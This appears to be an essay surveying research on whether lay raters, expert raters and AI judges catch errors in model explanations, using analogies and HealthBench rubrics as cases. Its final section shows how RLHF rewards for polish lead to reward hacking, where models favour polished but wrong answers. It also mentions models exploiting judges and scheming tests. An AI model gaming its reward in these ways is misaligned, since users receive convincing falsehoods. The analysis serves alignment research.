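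| Format of the solution | Overall favourite | Planted errors located | Sound solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, followed by the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Sequence of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

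With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants identified the exact step with the error 95.5% of the time and rarely raised a false alarm. They had no special training, but they could do the arithmetic and check the logic themselves, so they were not lay raters on these tasks in the way they would be when judging an explanation about enzymes.

Lim and colleagues stress that people did not prefer the format that served them best. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, people failed to locate more than 40% of errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms as with plain steps. This fits the other evidence that people's preferences do not always match correctness, but three details weaken the contrast. The plan format won the vote by 13 people to 11. Each participant judged one solution per format, so every percentage in the last two columns rests on fewer than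 50 judgments. The researchers also planted factual errors in only two of the formats, the sequence of smaller problems and the general template, so the test was not quite the same for all six.

Seeing the same problem in six formats probably also made the errors easier to find, because participants could notice where a flawed solution departed from a sound one they had just read. Raters who compare two answers to one prompt have a little of this advantage. In the antibiotic case, they would see that the two accounts disagree about what the enzyme does, but not which account is right.

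People can spot a contradiction without outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT's help, and found that the participants treated inconsistencies as a sign that the model was unreliable. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answers were right, whether they came with an explanation, and whether they came with links to sources.

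Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, both right and wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when the explanation was consistent or there was no explanation. Real chatbots had produced these contradictory explanations, which makes the finding more realistic, but the contradictions occurred in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. Something else about those three questions may account for part of the effect.

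Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. Sources did not prevent overconfidence, since participants who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

In the study by Si and colleagues, reading Wikipedia passages helped people only slightly in judging the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. People who read the passages were right 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw only the claim. Both groups did much better than people who read ChatGPT's explanation, who were right 35% of the time. The passages may have helped so little because they contained all the necessary evidence for only 82% of the claims. The claims ChatGPT got wrong may also have been hard, since it had the same passages when it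 judged them. People who saw both the explanation and the passages did no better than those who saw the passages alone.

People also have to check an explanation to find its errors. In interviews for *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, one participant called the results clear and easy to understand and reported high trust in ChatGPT, although the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws. Across all the sessions, the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data. Charts aren't explanations, and the participants were trying to finish a task rather than assess an answer, but so are many ordinary users who click thumbs up or thumbs down.

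### What decides whether an error gets through

Students in Lim and colleagues' study located 95.5% of the errors in step-by-step reasoning from a recent model, while graduates in Palod and colleagues' study read similar material and rejected 46% of the wrong answers. These results are not directly comparable, because one study used planted errors and the other used a model's real mistakes, and because finding a faulty step is a different task from judging an answer. But the most obvious difference is that the students could redo each step, which the graduates mostly could not do.

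A comparison within the second study supports this reading. Participants who saw only the answer, with no explanation, judged it correctly 80% of the time on problems where they said they knew the answer at once, and 47% of the time on problems they said they could not solve. On the first kind of problem, they had an answer of their own to compare with the one they were shown. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only a small share of the judgments were about problems of this kind, and problems that people recognise are probably easier in other ways too.

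General confidence in a subject is a poor substitute for this specific knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who expected to get more than half of the questions in a subject right with people who expected to do worse. With GPT-3.5's explanations, the first group ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60% of the time and the second group 58%, which is no real evidence that the first group judged better. A developer who selected raters by asking them which subjects they knew well might therefore gain very little.

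In the successful cases, readers could check the explanation against an independent point of comparison. This can be another sentence in the same explanation, a calculation they can do, a fact they already know, or a source they open and understand. When a wrong explanation offers none of these, readers have only its length, tone and vocabulary to go on, which are weak evidence of whether it is true. Checking also takes time. In Si and colleagues' study, participants took two and a half times as long to read the passages as to read an explanation, so a rater paid by the comparison would earn less per hour by checking.

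This also means that the errors lay readers catch are not representative of the errors models make. A model that no longer contradicts itself or gets its arithmetic wrong makes fewer of the errors lay readers are good at catching. It may still make errors like the false account of the antibiotic, which readers can't detect by looking for contradictions or checking the arithmetic.

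## Flawed analogies as a test case

Lay readers catch errors when they can compare an explanation with something they already know, but a model can write a familiar analogy for a false explanation as easily as for a true one. A model explaining the drug interaction might compare the blood thinner to water running into a bath and the liver enzyme to the drain. The antibiotic half-blocks the drain, so the water level rises. To defend the false account, a model could compare the enzyme to a paper shredder that speeds up and fills the room with shreds. Readers know how baths and shredders work, but neither analogy shows them what the antibiotic does to the enzyme.

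Analogies are a useful test case because psychologists have a fairly exact account of what someone claims by drawing one. We can use that account to work out what a reader must know to notice that an analogy is wrong.

### What makes an analogy sound

The account is called structure mapping, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general agreement on it. Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, describe an analogy as a link between a familiar domain, here called the source, and an unfamiliar one, the target. The analogy pairs objects in the source with objects in the target, and claims that relations between the source objects also hold between their partners. If b₁ and b₂ are objects in the source, t₁ and t₂ are their partners in the target, and R is a relation, the claim is

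R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂)

When a teacher compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The analogy carries over the relation "revolves around" but not the properties of single objects, so someone who objects that the nucleus isn't yellow and hot has misunderstood the analogy. The relation "hotter than" doesn't carry over either, because unlike "more massive than", it isn't part of the system of causes that explains why planets go round the sun. Gentner and Gentner call this preference for connected relations systematicity.

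An analogy is sound for a given conclusion if all the relations that lead to the conclusion hold in the target. The arrow in the formula therefore shows only what might hold in the target. As Gentner and Gentner note, people have to check this against what they already know about the target.

Soundness is different from surface similarity. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) gives "Heat is like water" as an example of an analogy, which rests on shared relations, and "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" as an example of a match in appearance only. Soundness is also different from vividness, or how easily a reader can picture the source, since the shredder is at least as vivid as the bath.

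People can tell sound analogies from superficial ones under the right conditions. Gentner and colleagues had participants read a large set of stories. Later, participants read a second set and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They also rated how well conclusions drawn from one story would apply to the other. Surface similarity largely determined which stories they recalled, but their soundness ratings depended on shared relations, such as a common chain of causes.

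These participants had read both stories, so they knew the target as well as the source. People seem to do worse when the target is harder for them. Gentner and colleagues cite a 1987 study in which Reed asked people how useful one maths problem would be for solving another. They rated some problems with a similar story but different mathematics higher than problems with the same mathematics and a different story. Gentner and colleagues suggest that the participants may have lacked the knowledge to recognise a good match. Gentner and colleagues also cite Novick (1988), in which expert mathematicians were much better than novices at discarding misleading matches.

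### Two resistors

Electricity is a good worked example because, as Gentner and Gentner point out, its mechanisms are essentially invisible and no single analogy is accurate in every respect. In the most common analogy, a battery is a pump, a wire is a pipe and a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. Voltage corresponds to water pressure and current to the rate of flow. The analogy correctly predicts that current rises with voltage and falls with resistance.

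Gentner and Gentner compare this with a second analogy, in which current is a moving crowd and a resistor can be a gate that people have to pass through. Gentner (1981), in *Generative Analogies as Mental Models*, quotes someone who similarly likens adding resistance to closing a lane on a highway.

A 9-volt battery connected to a 3-ohm resistor produces a current of 3 amperes, because current is voltage divided by resistance. A second 3-ohm resistor added in series sits on the same path as the first, so the resistances add up to 6 ohms and the current falls to 1.5 amperes. If the second resistor is added in parallel instead, it has its own path between the battery's terminals. Each resistor then has the full 9 volts across it and carries 3 amperes, so the total current rises to 6 amperes.

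Suppose that in one explanation, resistors are like rocks in a stream, so more obstacles mean less flow. In another, they are like gates in a fence, so a second gate lets more people through.

| Where the second resistor goes | Total current | "More obstacles, less flow" | "A second gate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In series | Falls from 3 to 1.5 amperes | Predicts a fall (right) | Predicts a rise (wrong) |
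| In parallel | Rises from 3 to 6 amperes | Predicts a fall (wrong) | Predicts a rise (right) |

For the parallel circuit, the obstacle analogy predicts that the current will fall, but it doubles. Both analogies start from true statements, since rocks do slow a stream and a second gate does let more people through a fence. Which analogy fits depends on whether the new resistor lies on the circuit's old path or opens a new one. A reader who doesn't know what "in parallel" means can't learn this by thinking harder about streams or fences. The obstacle analogy fails because it pairs a parallel resistor with an obstacle in the same channel. A comparison with water can still work if the resistor is paired with a second pipe beside the first, since adding that pipe would also increase the flow.

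Even the gate analogy can mislead a reader about the same circuit. If people reach the fence in a steady trickle, a second gate only takes some of them away from the first. A reader who pictures this will expect the original resistor to carry less current, but it still carries 3 amperes as long as the battery holds its voltage.

Someone who knows circuits can warn readers where an analogy might mislead them. The University of Western Australia's *Electrical circuits 3*, a background sheet for teachers, compares parallel resistors to airport check-in counters and adds a note that the total depends on the number of travellers, not on how fast staff process each one. A reader would have no reason to expect that restriction from the counters alone.

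### Why the reader ends up judging the source

The worry about lay raters and analogies comes down to a short argument:

1. To check an analogy, a reader has to know whether the relations behind its conclusion hold in the target.
2. Writers usually give lay readers an analogy because those readers don't know the target.
3. So lay readers usually cannot check the analogy, and judge instead whether it is true of the source and easy to follow.

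The second premise is weaker, because ignorance of a subject is a matter of degree. Someone who has never heard of Ohm's law may still know that plugging in too many appliances blows a fuse. This seems to conflict with "more obstacles, less flow", because a fuse blows when the current is too high. But to use this knowledge, the reader has to realise that household appliances are wired in parallel, or at least that they resemble the resistors in the question.

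The argument also leaves open how well a reader can do with partial knowledge. There are three obvious ways to try.

One is to look for places where the analogy breaks down. Finding differences is easy, since a resistor is unlike a gate in countless ways, but most of them don't affect the conclusion. Systematicity narrows the search: a reader can ask which relations the conclusion depends on and ignore the rest. In the parallel circuit, that leads to the right question, which is whether the second resistor opens a new path. The reader still needs an answer from somewhere. (An opponent who knows the subject could supply it, which is part of the case for debate.)

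Some analogies also contradict themselves or common sense. Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write 30 analogies for ten concepts from high-school physics and biology. Three of the researchers checked them and found only 16 correct. In about a quarter of the 30, objects behaved in ways that broke physical laws or common sense. In just under a quarter, the same object played different roles at different points, and one analogy contradicted itself. A careful lay reader might notice many of these errors. But just under a quarter of the 30 misrepresented the concept itself, and a reader has to know the concept to see that kind of error.

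Another method is to compare several analogies. In 1989 Spiro and colleagues proposed using multiple analogies to counter the misconceptions that a single one can cause. A reader who sees both the rocks and the gates learns that the two analogies conflict about the parallel circuit, but not which to reject. A teacher knows what each analogy gets wrong and can therefore choose a set that correct one another.

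*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* describes a hypothetical drone maker that plans to charge customers by the flight hour and maintain the drones itself. A jet-engine maker that charges by the hour is a closer match for this plan than a company that sells cheap razors and expensive blades. Like the drone maker, the razor company has a durable product and recurring payments, but it profits from the blades, whereas maintenance would probably be a cost to the drone maker. Someone comparing the two analogies has to know where the drone maker's profit would come from.

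The experiment in the same study had more encouraging results for people. In it, 199 people and eight language models received business problems along with stories that might or might not supply the solution. With a hint that an analogy might help, people missed most of the valid matches, but 70% to 75% of the matches they made were right. The models found nearly all the valid matches but also made spurious ones, some of which were internally coherent. People may therefore be fairly cautious about applying a wrong analogy. However, they were solving problems whose circumstances they had read about, not judging a finished analogy about an unfamiliar subject.

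The last method is to test a prediction. Anyone with a battery, two resistors and a meter can find out in a minute which analogy is right about the parallel circuit, without understanding why. This is the best of the three methods when it is available, but a rater comparing answers on a screen rarely has the equipment. Some tests are also unsafe. Testing the bath and shredder analogies this way would mean taking the two drugs together, which nobody should do.

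### What studies of analogies have found

Shao and colleagues also tested how analogies affect students. They first had GPT-4o choose the best of three analogies for each concept. All five of its choices for biology were correct, but three of the five for physics were not. They then tested 49 first-year students at a Chinese high school on four concepts the students had not yet studied. One group had textbook explanations, and the other had the same explanations preceded by GPT-4o's analogies. Excluding incomplete papers left 22 students in each group.

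Students given analogies did better on the biology questions (p = 0.042) but not on the physics questions, and they were more confident in both subjects. The biology result could easily be due to chance, because the groups were small and there were many comparisons. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy appeared in several parts of the test. Within each group, confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, and the largest gain in confidence was for wave-particle duality, where the analogy produced no significant gain in accuracy.

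One of the four analogies, for nuclear fission and fusion, was incorrect, and students who saw it did no better than the textbook group on any of the five questions on that topic. The researchers interviewed four students from the analogy group, and some of them had noticed that the analogy was wrong and could name specific errors. They also had the textbook explanation, so they could compare the two. But two of the four said they read the analogy first and didn't go back to the textbook if the answer already seemed clear.

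A correct analogy could also lower accuracy. The one for the immune response described how plasma cells release antibodies but left out the other cells that recognise the invader. On one question, students who had seen the analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than those who had not, and their wrong answers suggest that some thought plasma cells did the recognising. Students could hardly have spotted the omission by examining the analogy, because everything in it was true.

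He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) found in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* that analogies did not help people judge an AI system's advice. They asked 280 people, most of whom reported no knowledge of skin cancer, to classify 14 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Participants answered alone, then saw the system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong for four of the images. Some participants also read which features had led to the advice and how strongly each one counted, and some of these read an analogy as well. One analogy compared a definite sign of malignancy to a beak, which is a definite sign of a bird.

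Final accuracy was between 62% and 65% in all five groups, with no significant difference between them. The analogies might not have helped because, like the beak analogy, they could make the phrase "definite sign" easier to grasp without giving any evidence that the feature is a definite sign of cancer. The researchers had selected true, simple analogies and matched them to the weight that the AI system gave each feature, so a participant could read a true statement about birds next to wrong advice about a lesion.

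Participants who found the analogies helpful also tended to trust the system more (correlation about 0.3), but perceived helpfulness was not significantly related to how they used its advice. Many did not find the analogies helpful at all, and one complained that they stated the obvious.

Crowd workers, not a language model, had written these analogies. In an earlier part of the study, He and colleagues had five people with some training in machine learning rate a sample of them. The targets were familiar, such as which foods are high in calories, but the raters barely agreed on whether the relations in source and target were similar (0.17, where 0 means chance). One analogy compared lemon being rare in high-calorie food to hair being irrelevant for recognising a human. Three raters gave it the lowest possible score for similarity of relations and one gave it the highest. People who know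 the target can therefore still disagree about whether a mapping holds, at least when the analogy is as loose as this one.

The raters' scores for helpfulness correlated more strongly with simplicity (0.47) than with similarity of relations (0.37) or with how well the individual parts matched (0.19). If raters in RLHF judge the same way, they will reward an analogy more for being simple than for being sound.

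*Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) also separates how sensible a model-written analogy seems from whether its mapping holds. Barakat and Kochmar tested twelve models, mostly small or older ones, and had another model score the analogies from 1 to 3. The analogies averaged 2.46 for coherence (whether the comparison made intuitive sense) but only 1.84 for soundness of mapping. These scores depend on the reliability of the scoring model, which matched human ratings least well on soundness.

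Seven graduate students rated 45 of the analogies on the same scales. They agreed slightly less on soundness of mapping (0.34) than on coherence (0.38), and most on which of three analogies would be most useful for learning (0.48). The differences are small but in the same direction as those in the agreement figures from Feustel and colleagues.

None of these studies measured how often lay readers accept a flawed analogy written by a model, and no other published study seems to have. Shao and colleagues came closest, but their test included only one incorrect analogy, and they learned only from interviews that students had noticed the errors. The claim that lay readers cannot detect unsound analogies therefore rests on the argument that they lack the necessary knowledge and on studies of other kinds of explanation.

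Researchers could test this with the two resistors by showing the gate analogy to some readers as an explanation of the parallel circuit and to others as an explanation of the series circuit. The analogy would be equally vivid, fluent and long in both cases, but sound in only one. Readers who judged only the source would accept it equally often for both circuits, giving a d′ of 0, while readers who knew circuits would accept it only where it was sound. Using analogies that contain a model's own mistakes would make the test more realistic, but experts would then have to label each mapping as sound or unsound. The raters in He and colleagues' study disagreed, which suggests that some of those labels would be hard to settle.

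## Whether expert raters or AI judges solve the problem

A developer who wants the reward to follow correctness could pay specialists, such as pharmacists, rather than lay people to rate answers. Another option is to use a second AI model, which has been trained on a good deal of pharmacology and costs far less. The two work best together, with specialists listing what a correct answer must contain and the AI model checking answers against the list. Even this combination doesn't cover some of the hardest questions.

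### What an expert adds

Experts can check an explanation against what they know about the subject, including which mistakes are common and what a complete answer has to cover. Omissions are especially hard for lay raters to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. If an answer explained the enzyme correctly but didn't mention that the patient needs an early blood test, a pharmacist would probably notice and a lay rater probably wouldn't.

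The simplest way to use expert knowledge is to have experts label answers directly. For *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025), 17 specialists, including six physicians and five pharmacists, put questions from their field to 13 models. They accepted or rejected each answer and identified errors, outdated or unsafe advice, and critical omissions. But *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that most experts testing a system for scholarly questions did not check whether its citations were accurate, although they were exacting about numbers, tables and mathematics.

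A direct label also covers only one answer, and a model in training keeps producing new ones. An expert can instead write a reference answer for a less knowledgeable judge to compare with each new answer, or a rubric that lists what an answer to that question should and should not contain.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health, with scoring guides written by physicians. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe it, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is

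score = (sum of points for all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all positive points available)

with anything below 0 counted as 0. In one of their examples, a user asks about a patient with haemophilia whose blood pressure is falling after a bleed into a joint. An answer earns 10 points for telling the user straight away to call for help, 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor and 7 for mentioning fluids. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. The answer they tested mentioned fluids but did none of the rest, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which counts as 0.

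A guide like this lets people without expertise rate answers using an expert's knowledge. For the antibiotic question, a pharmacist could write "States that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner (+10)" and "States that it speeds up the breakdown (−10)". A rater who knows no pharmacology could then tell the two accounts apart. But raters using the guide would penalise only the errors its author foresaw. An answer that gave the right mechanism but added an unforeseen false claim would still get full marks.

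Physicians do not always agree on whether an answer meets a criterion. Of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench, 186 also marked answers against 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 resulting judgments. Nearly every case had two markers, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The physicians' agreement was therefore a little under 0.4 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

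Differences between individual physicians, such as unusual harshness or leniency, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% where nothing was uncertain and 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement a little by giving raters fuller cases, but most of it remains unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas found no benefit from matching physicians to cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had marked, so they could have missed a real benefit.

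An AI model can apply these criteria about as well as a physician. On a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians' marks, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. But the physicians who wrote the criteria had already supplied much of the medical knowledge for this task.

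### Whether AI models can write the guides too

Writing a guide for every question takes a lot of expert time. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour and that some tasks take several hours. Developers would save most of this time and money if AI models could write the guides.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with several kinds of reward, all set by an AI judge, and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

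| What the AI judge had when it set the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written guide, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Guide written by physicians | 34.8% |
| AI-written guide, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written guides worked as well as the physicians' guides when the AI model started from a reference answer that an expert or a stronger model had written. One good answer from an expert may therefore provide much of the benefit of a full guide.

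A later study with stronger models is less encouraging. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three AI models write marking guides for 105 HealthBench questions without reference answers. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its own answers to meet or fail every criterion in either the AI-written guide or the physicians' guide, and the study measured how the answers' marks on the other guide changed. Answers edited to fail an AI-written guide lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. Answers edited to meet all of Claude Opus 5's guide gained only 11% of the physicians' criteria they had missed, and those edited to meet the other two models' guides showed no clear gain.

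So AI-written guides were good for detecting that an answer had got worse but poor for showing how to improve it by the physicians' standards. A strong model's answer may already include most of what another model would put in a guide, and lack mainly what only a physician would include. Gunjal and colleagues trained a much weaker model, which had more obvious things to learn.

Experts can also review guides instead of writing them. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three specialists voted on each proposed criterion and suggested changes, and a criterion needed two votes to be kept. This saves time, but reviewers may overlook criteria missing from the list.

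### Experience without accuracy

Experience in a field doesn't guarantee accuracy on a particular question. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests had to pick the winner from each of 50 pairs of web page designs. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different customers and measures which version sells more. Excluding tests they recognised, the practitioners were right 48.5% of the time overall and 49.3% of the time on the answers they felt most confident about. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right.

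Yet they agreed with one another quite well, at 0.53 on the scale where 0 means chance, which is higher than the rough figure for HealthBench's physicians. Dooskin converts the correlation between their answers, ρ, into an effective number of independent experts:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 15 and ρ = 0.54, this comes to about 1.8, so fifteen people who had learned the same rules of thumb gave about as much information as two independent people would have. A developer who checked only how much they agreed would have thought they were reliable.

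Dooskin, whose company sells AI predictions of such tests, labels his result exploratory. Given the margin of error, the true accuracy could be from about 38% to 59%. Predicting customers' behavior from a screenshot is also unlike judging an explanation, and the screenshots may not contain the answer. A pharmacist is in a better position with the blood thinner, because pharmacology does answer that question. A developer therefore needs to know how often a rater is right on the relevant kind of question, and years of experience are a poor substitute for that information.

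Expert knowledge may also become insufficient as models improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that AI models may make different mistakes from people, so an expert's knowledge of typical errors would be less useful. For instance, an AI agent writing a test for whether another model is secretly scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to that model that it is being tested. Future models may also give arguments that no human expert can follow.

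This is a forecast rather than a measurement. Experts can sometimes check a result without following the argument for it, for example by running an experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing has often corrected bad judgment in science, but they worry about cases where an error could do serious harm before anyone discovers it.

### Who chooses the experts?

The people who hire raters for pharmacology questions may not know pharmacology themselves, so they have to trust the raters. Hardwig (1985) discusses this kind of dependence in *Epistemic Dependence*, listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could gather the evidence for some of these beliefs, but nobody has the time or the intellect to do so for all of them, as Almassi (2007) summarises the point in *Experts, Evidence,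 and Epistemic Independence*. Relying on experts is therefore reasonable but partly blind, because people who need an expert usually can't fully check the expert's reasons.

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that people cannot buy expertise they cannot recognise. His related essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who could afford to fund a cure for cancer. Someone may know how to produce one, but Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands of others who claim to. Some of them sincerely believe their claims, so checking for honesty wouldn't expose them. Similarly, a developer who doubles the pay for pharmacology raters will attract both people who know the subject and people who wrongly think they do.

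People can tell whether an expert has been right without following the expert's reasoning, by looking at a track record or setting a test with known answers. Dooskin's study shows that this can work. Customers had decided the answers, so anyone with the answer key could see that the practitioners were guessing, even without knowing anything about web design.

For most explanations, other experts have to write the answer key, so the developer still has to choose whom to trust. That is a smaller problem, since a few people can write a key for screening hundreds of raters, but keys contain mistakes too, as Yeadon and colleagues found. Tests also need to be long, because a rater who is right 60% of the time will score 50% or less on a 50-question test about one time in ten. And a test can cover only questions with known answers, whereas developers most need experts for questions without them.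 Alvin Goldman's work describes other kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts, which matter most for debate.

### AI judges without a guide

An AI judge with no guide or reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge, which can be better than a lay reader's. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. But plausible explanations can mislead AI judges too.

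Cai and colleagues tested 14 AI models and found that a plausible explanation lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by about 13 percentage points, from 42%. Explanations written to be persuasive had no more effect than plain ones. Models accepted answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time when the answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with generic filler text.

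Knowing the answer only partly protected models from persuasive explanations of wrong answers. On a set of easy questions, the models averaged 93% correct on their own, but they rejected only 84% of wrong answers shown without an explanation and 77% of those shown with a persuasive one. Two of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not accept more wrong answers when given persuasive explanations in the main test, though GPT-5.6 Luna did on a second set of images. Telling models to judge conservatively made them reject about a quarter more wrong answers on average, but it helped some models a lot and others not at all.

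Since explanations mainly made the models readier to accept any answer, the effect should partly cancel out when a judge compares two answers that both come with good explanations. It would not cancel out if only one answer had an explanation. Cai and colleagues tested judgments about images, so the size of the effect may differ for explanations in prose. (A model in training can also learn to exploit its judge, which is a separate problem.)

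AI judges also share mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't help much. In Dooskin's A/B tests, two different Gemini models agreed with each other at 0.74 but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. Sixteen votes from one model were worth about two independent votes. When Dooskin repeated one set of predictions, all 31 unanimous verdicts he could compare came out the same, but on new tests unanimous verdicts did no better than chance.

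### Which questions each can cover

Experts and AI judges together can cover common questions with settled answers. For example, many people ask about the same drug interactions, so a pharmacist can write one guide and an AI judge can apply it to thousands of answers. For a new drug or an unusual combination, the developer would need a pharmacist to rate the answers or write a new guide, which would cost much more per answer. An AI judge is safest to use alone when it can check the answer against something other than the explanation, such as a calculation or a trusted source.

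Neither expert raters nor AI judges are reliable where experts do no better than chance or can't follow the argument, or where the author of a grading guide did not foresee the error. If developers still train on ratings of such answers, the raters' mistakes become part of the reward.

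## How raters' errors enter the reward

A reward model can learn the right ranking from ratings that contain many mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random. Systematic errors, which push ratings in the same direction whenever some feature is present, are much harder to correct. If raters favour polished explanations, the reward model learns to score them higher, and more ratings only make it reproduce that preference more precisely. Both effects follow from the formula that turns raters' choices into scores.

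### Random flips and a taste for polish

Suppose that careful raters would choose the correct account of the drug interaction over the wrong one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point in reward. Now suppose that raters flip 30% of their choices at random, as they would if they tossed a coin on 60% of the comparisons. The correct account then wins with probability

0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.27 ≈ 0.59

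*ROPO* (2024) gives the general rule that if raters flip a share η of their choices, a true preference P becomes P + (1 − 2P)η. This stays on the same side of 50% as long as η is below one half. In the example, the gap in reward shrinks from 1 to about 0.37, but the correct account still scores higher. The developer needs roughly six to eight times as many comparisons to establish that account's lead with the same certainty. A developer who knows the flip rate can also invert the formula to estimate the true preference. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adds this kind of correction to direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

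Experiments with random errors mostly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on a standard test was 80% when a quarter of its training labels were replaced with random ones, 76% with half replaced and 72% with three quarters. It fell close to chance only when all the labels were random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on programming problems where automatic tests set the reward, and reversed some of the test results. Reversing 20% of them lowered performance by less than one percentage point and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the margins of error allow larger losses. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. The researchers drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong program earned a reward every time.

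Now replace the random flips with a taste for polish. Let the log-odds that a rater prefers A to B (the natural logarithm of the odds, which in the Bradley–Terry formula equals the gap in reward) be

1 × (correctness of A − correctness of B) + 2 × (polish of A − polish of B)

Suppose each unit of correctness adds 1 to the log-odds that raters choose an explanation, and each unit of polish adds 2. If the correct explanation is one unit more correct and the wrong one is one unit more polished, the log-odds in favour of the wrong one are 2 − 1 = 1, and raters choose it 73% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices is r = correctness + 2 × polish. It predicts the raters' choices well, so testing it on new comparisons by the same people would reveal no problem.

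These raters do care about correctness. When a correct and a wrong explanation are equally polished, they choose the correct one 73% of the time. If half of all explanations are polished, whether correct or not, they choose the correct one 67% of the time overall, compared with 59% for the raters who flip at random. Yet the reward learned from their choices ranks a polished wrong explanation above a plain correct one, and the reward learned from the random flippers doesn't. A developer therefore can't tell from average accuracy which kind of rater they have.

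### From the reward to the model

With β again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model π₀, a language model trained to the exact optimum writes an answer with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.5, the wrong account's one-point lead multiplies its probability relative to the correct one by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. If the model used to write the two equally often, it now writes the wrong one 88% of the time.

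Lowering β offsets the effect of random flips but worsens the effect of the taste for polish. With random flips, the correct account gains a factor of only 2.1 at β = 0.5, but lowering β to about 0.19 restores the factor of 7.4 that careful ratings would have given it. With the taste for polish, lowering β to 0.25 raises the wrong account's advantage from 7.4 to about 55.

Stronger optimisation can also help at first and then do harm, a pattern called overoptimisation. Suppose that before training, 59% of a model's explanations of some point are wrong and plain (reward 0), 40% are correct and plain (reward 1), and 1% are wrong and polished (reward 2).

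| Strength of penalty | Correct | Wrong but polished | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 1% | 0.42 |
| β = 1 | 62% | 4% | 0.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 72% | 13% | 0.99 |
| β = 0.25 | 42% | 57% | 1.56 |
| β = 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 1.78 |

At first, training mostly replaces plainly wrong explanations with correct ones. Later it replaces the correct explanations with polished but wrong ones, which were so rare at the start that a check of 50 answers would probably have found none. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal this later shift. The shift is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for reward hacking in RLHF in 2023.

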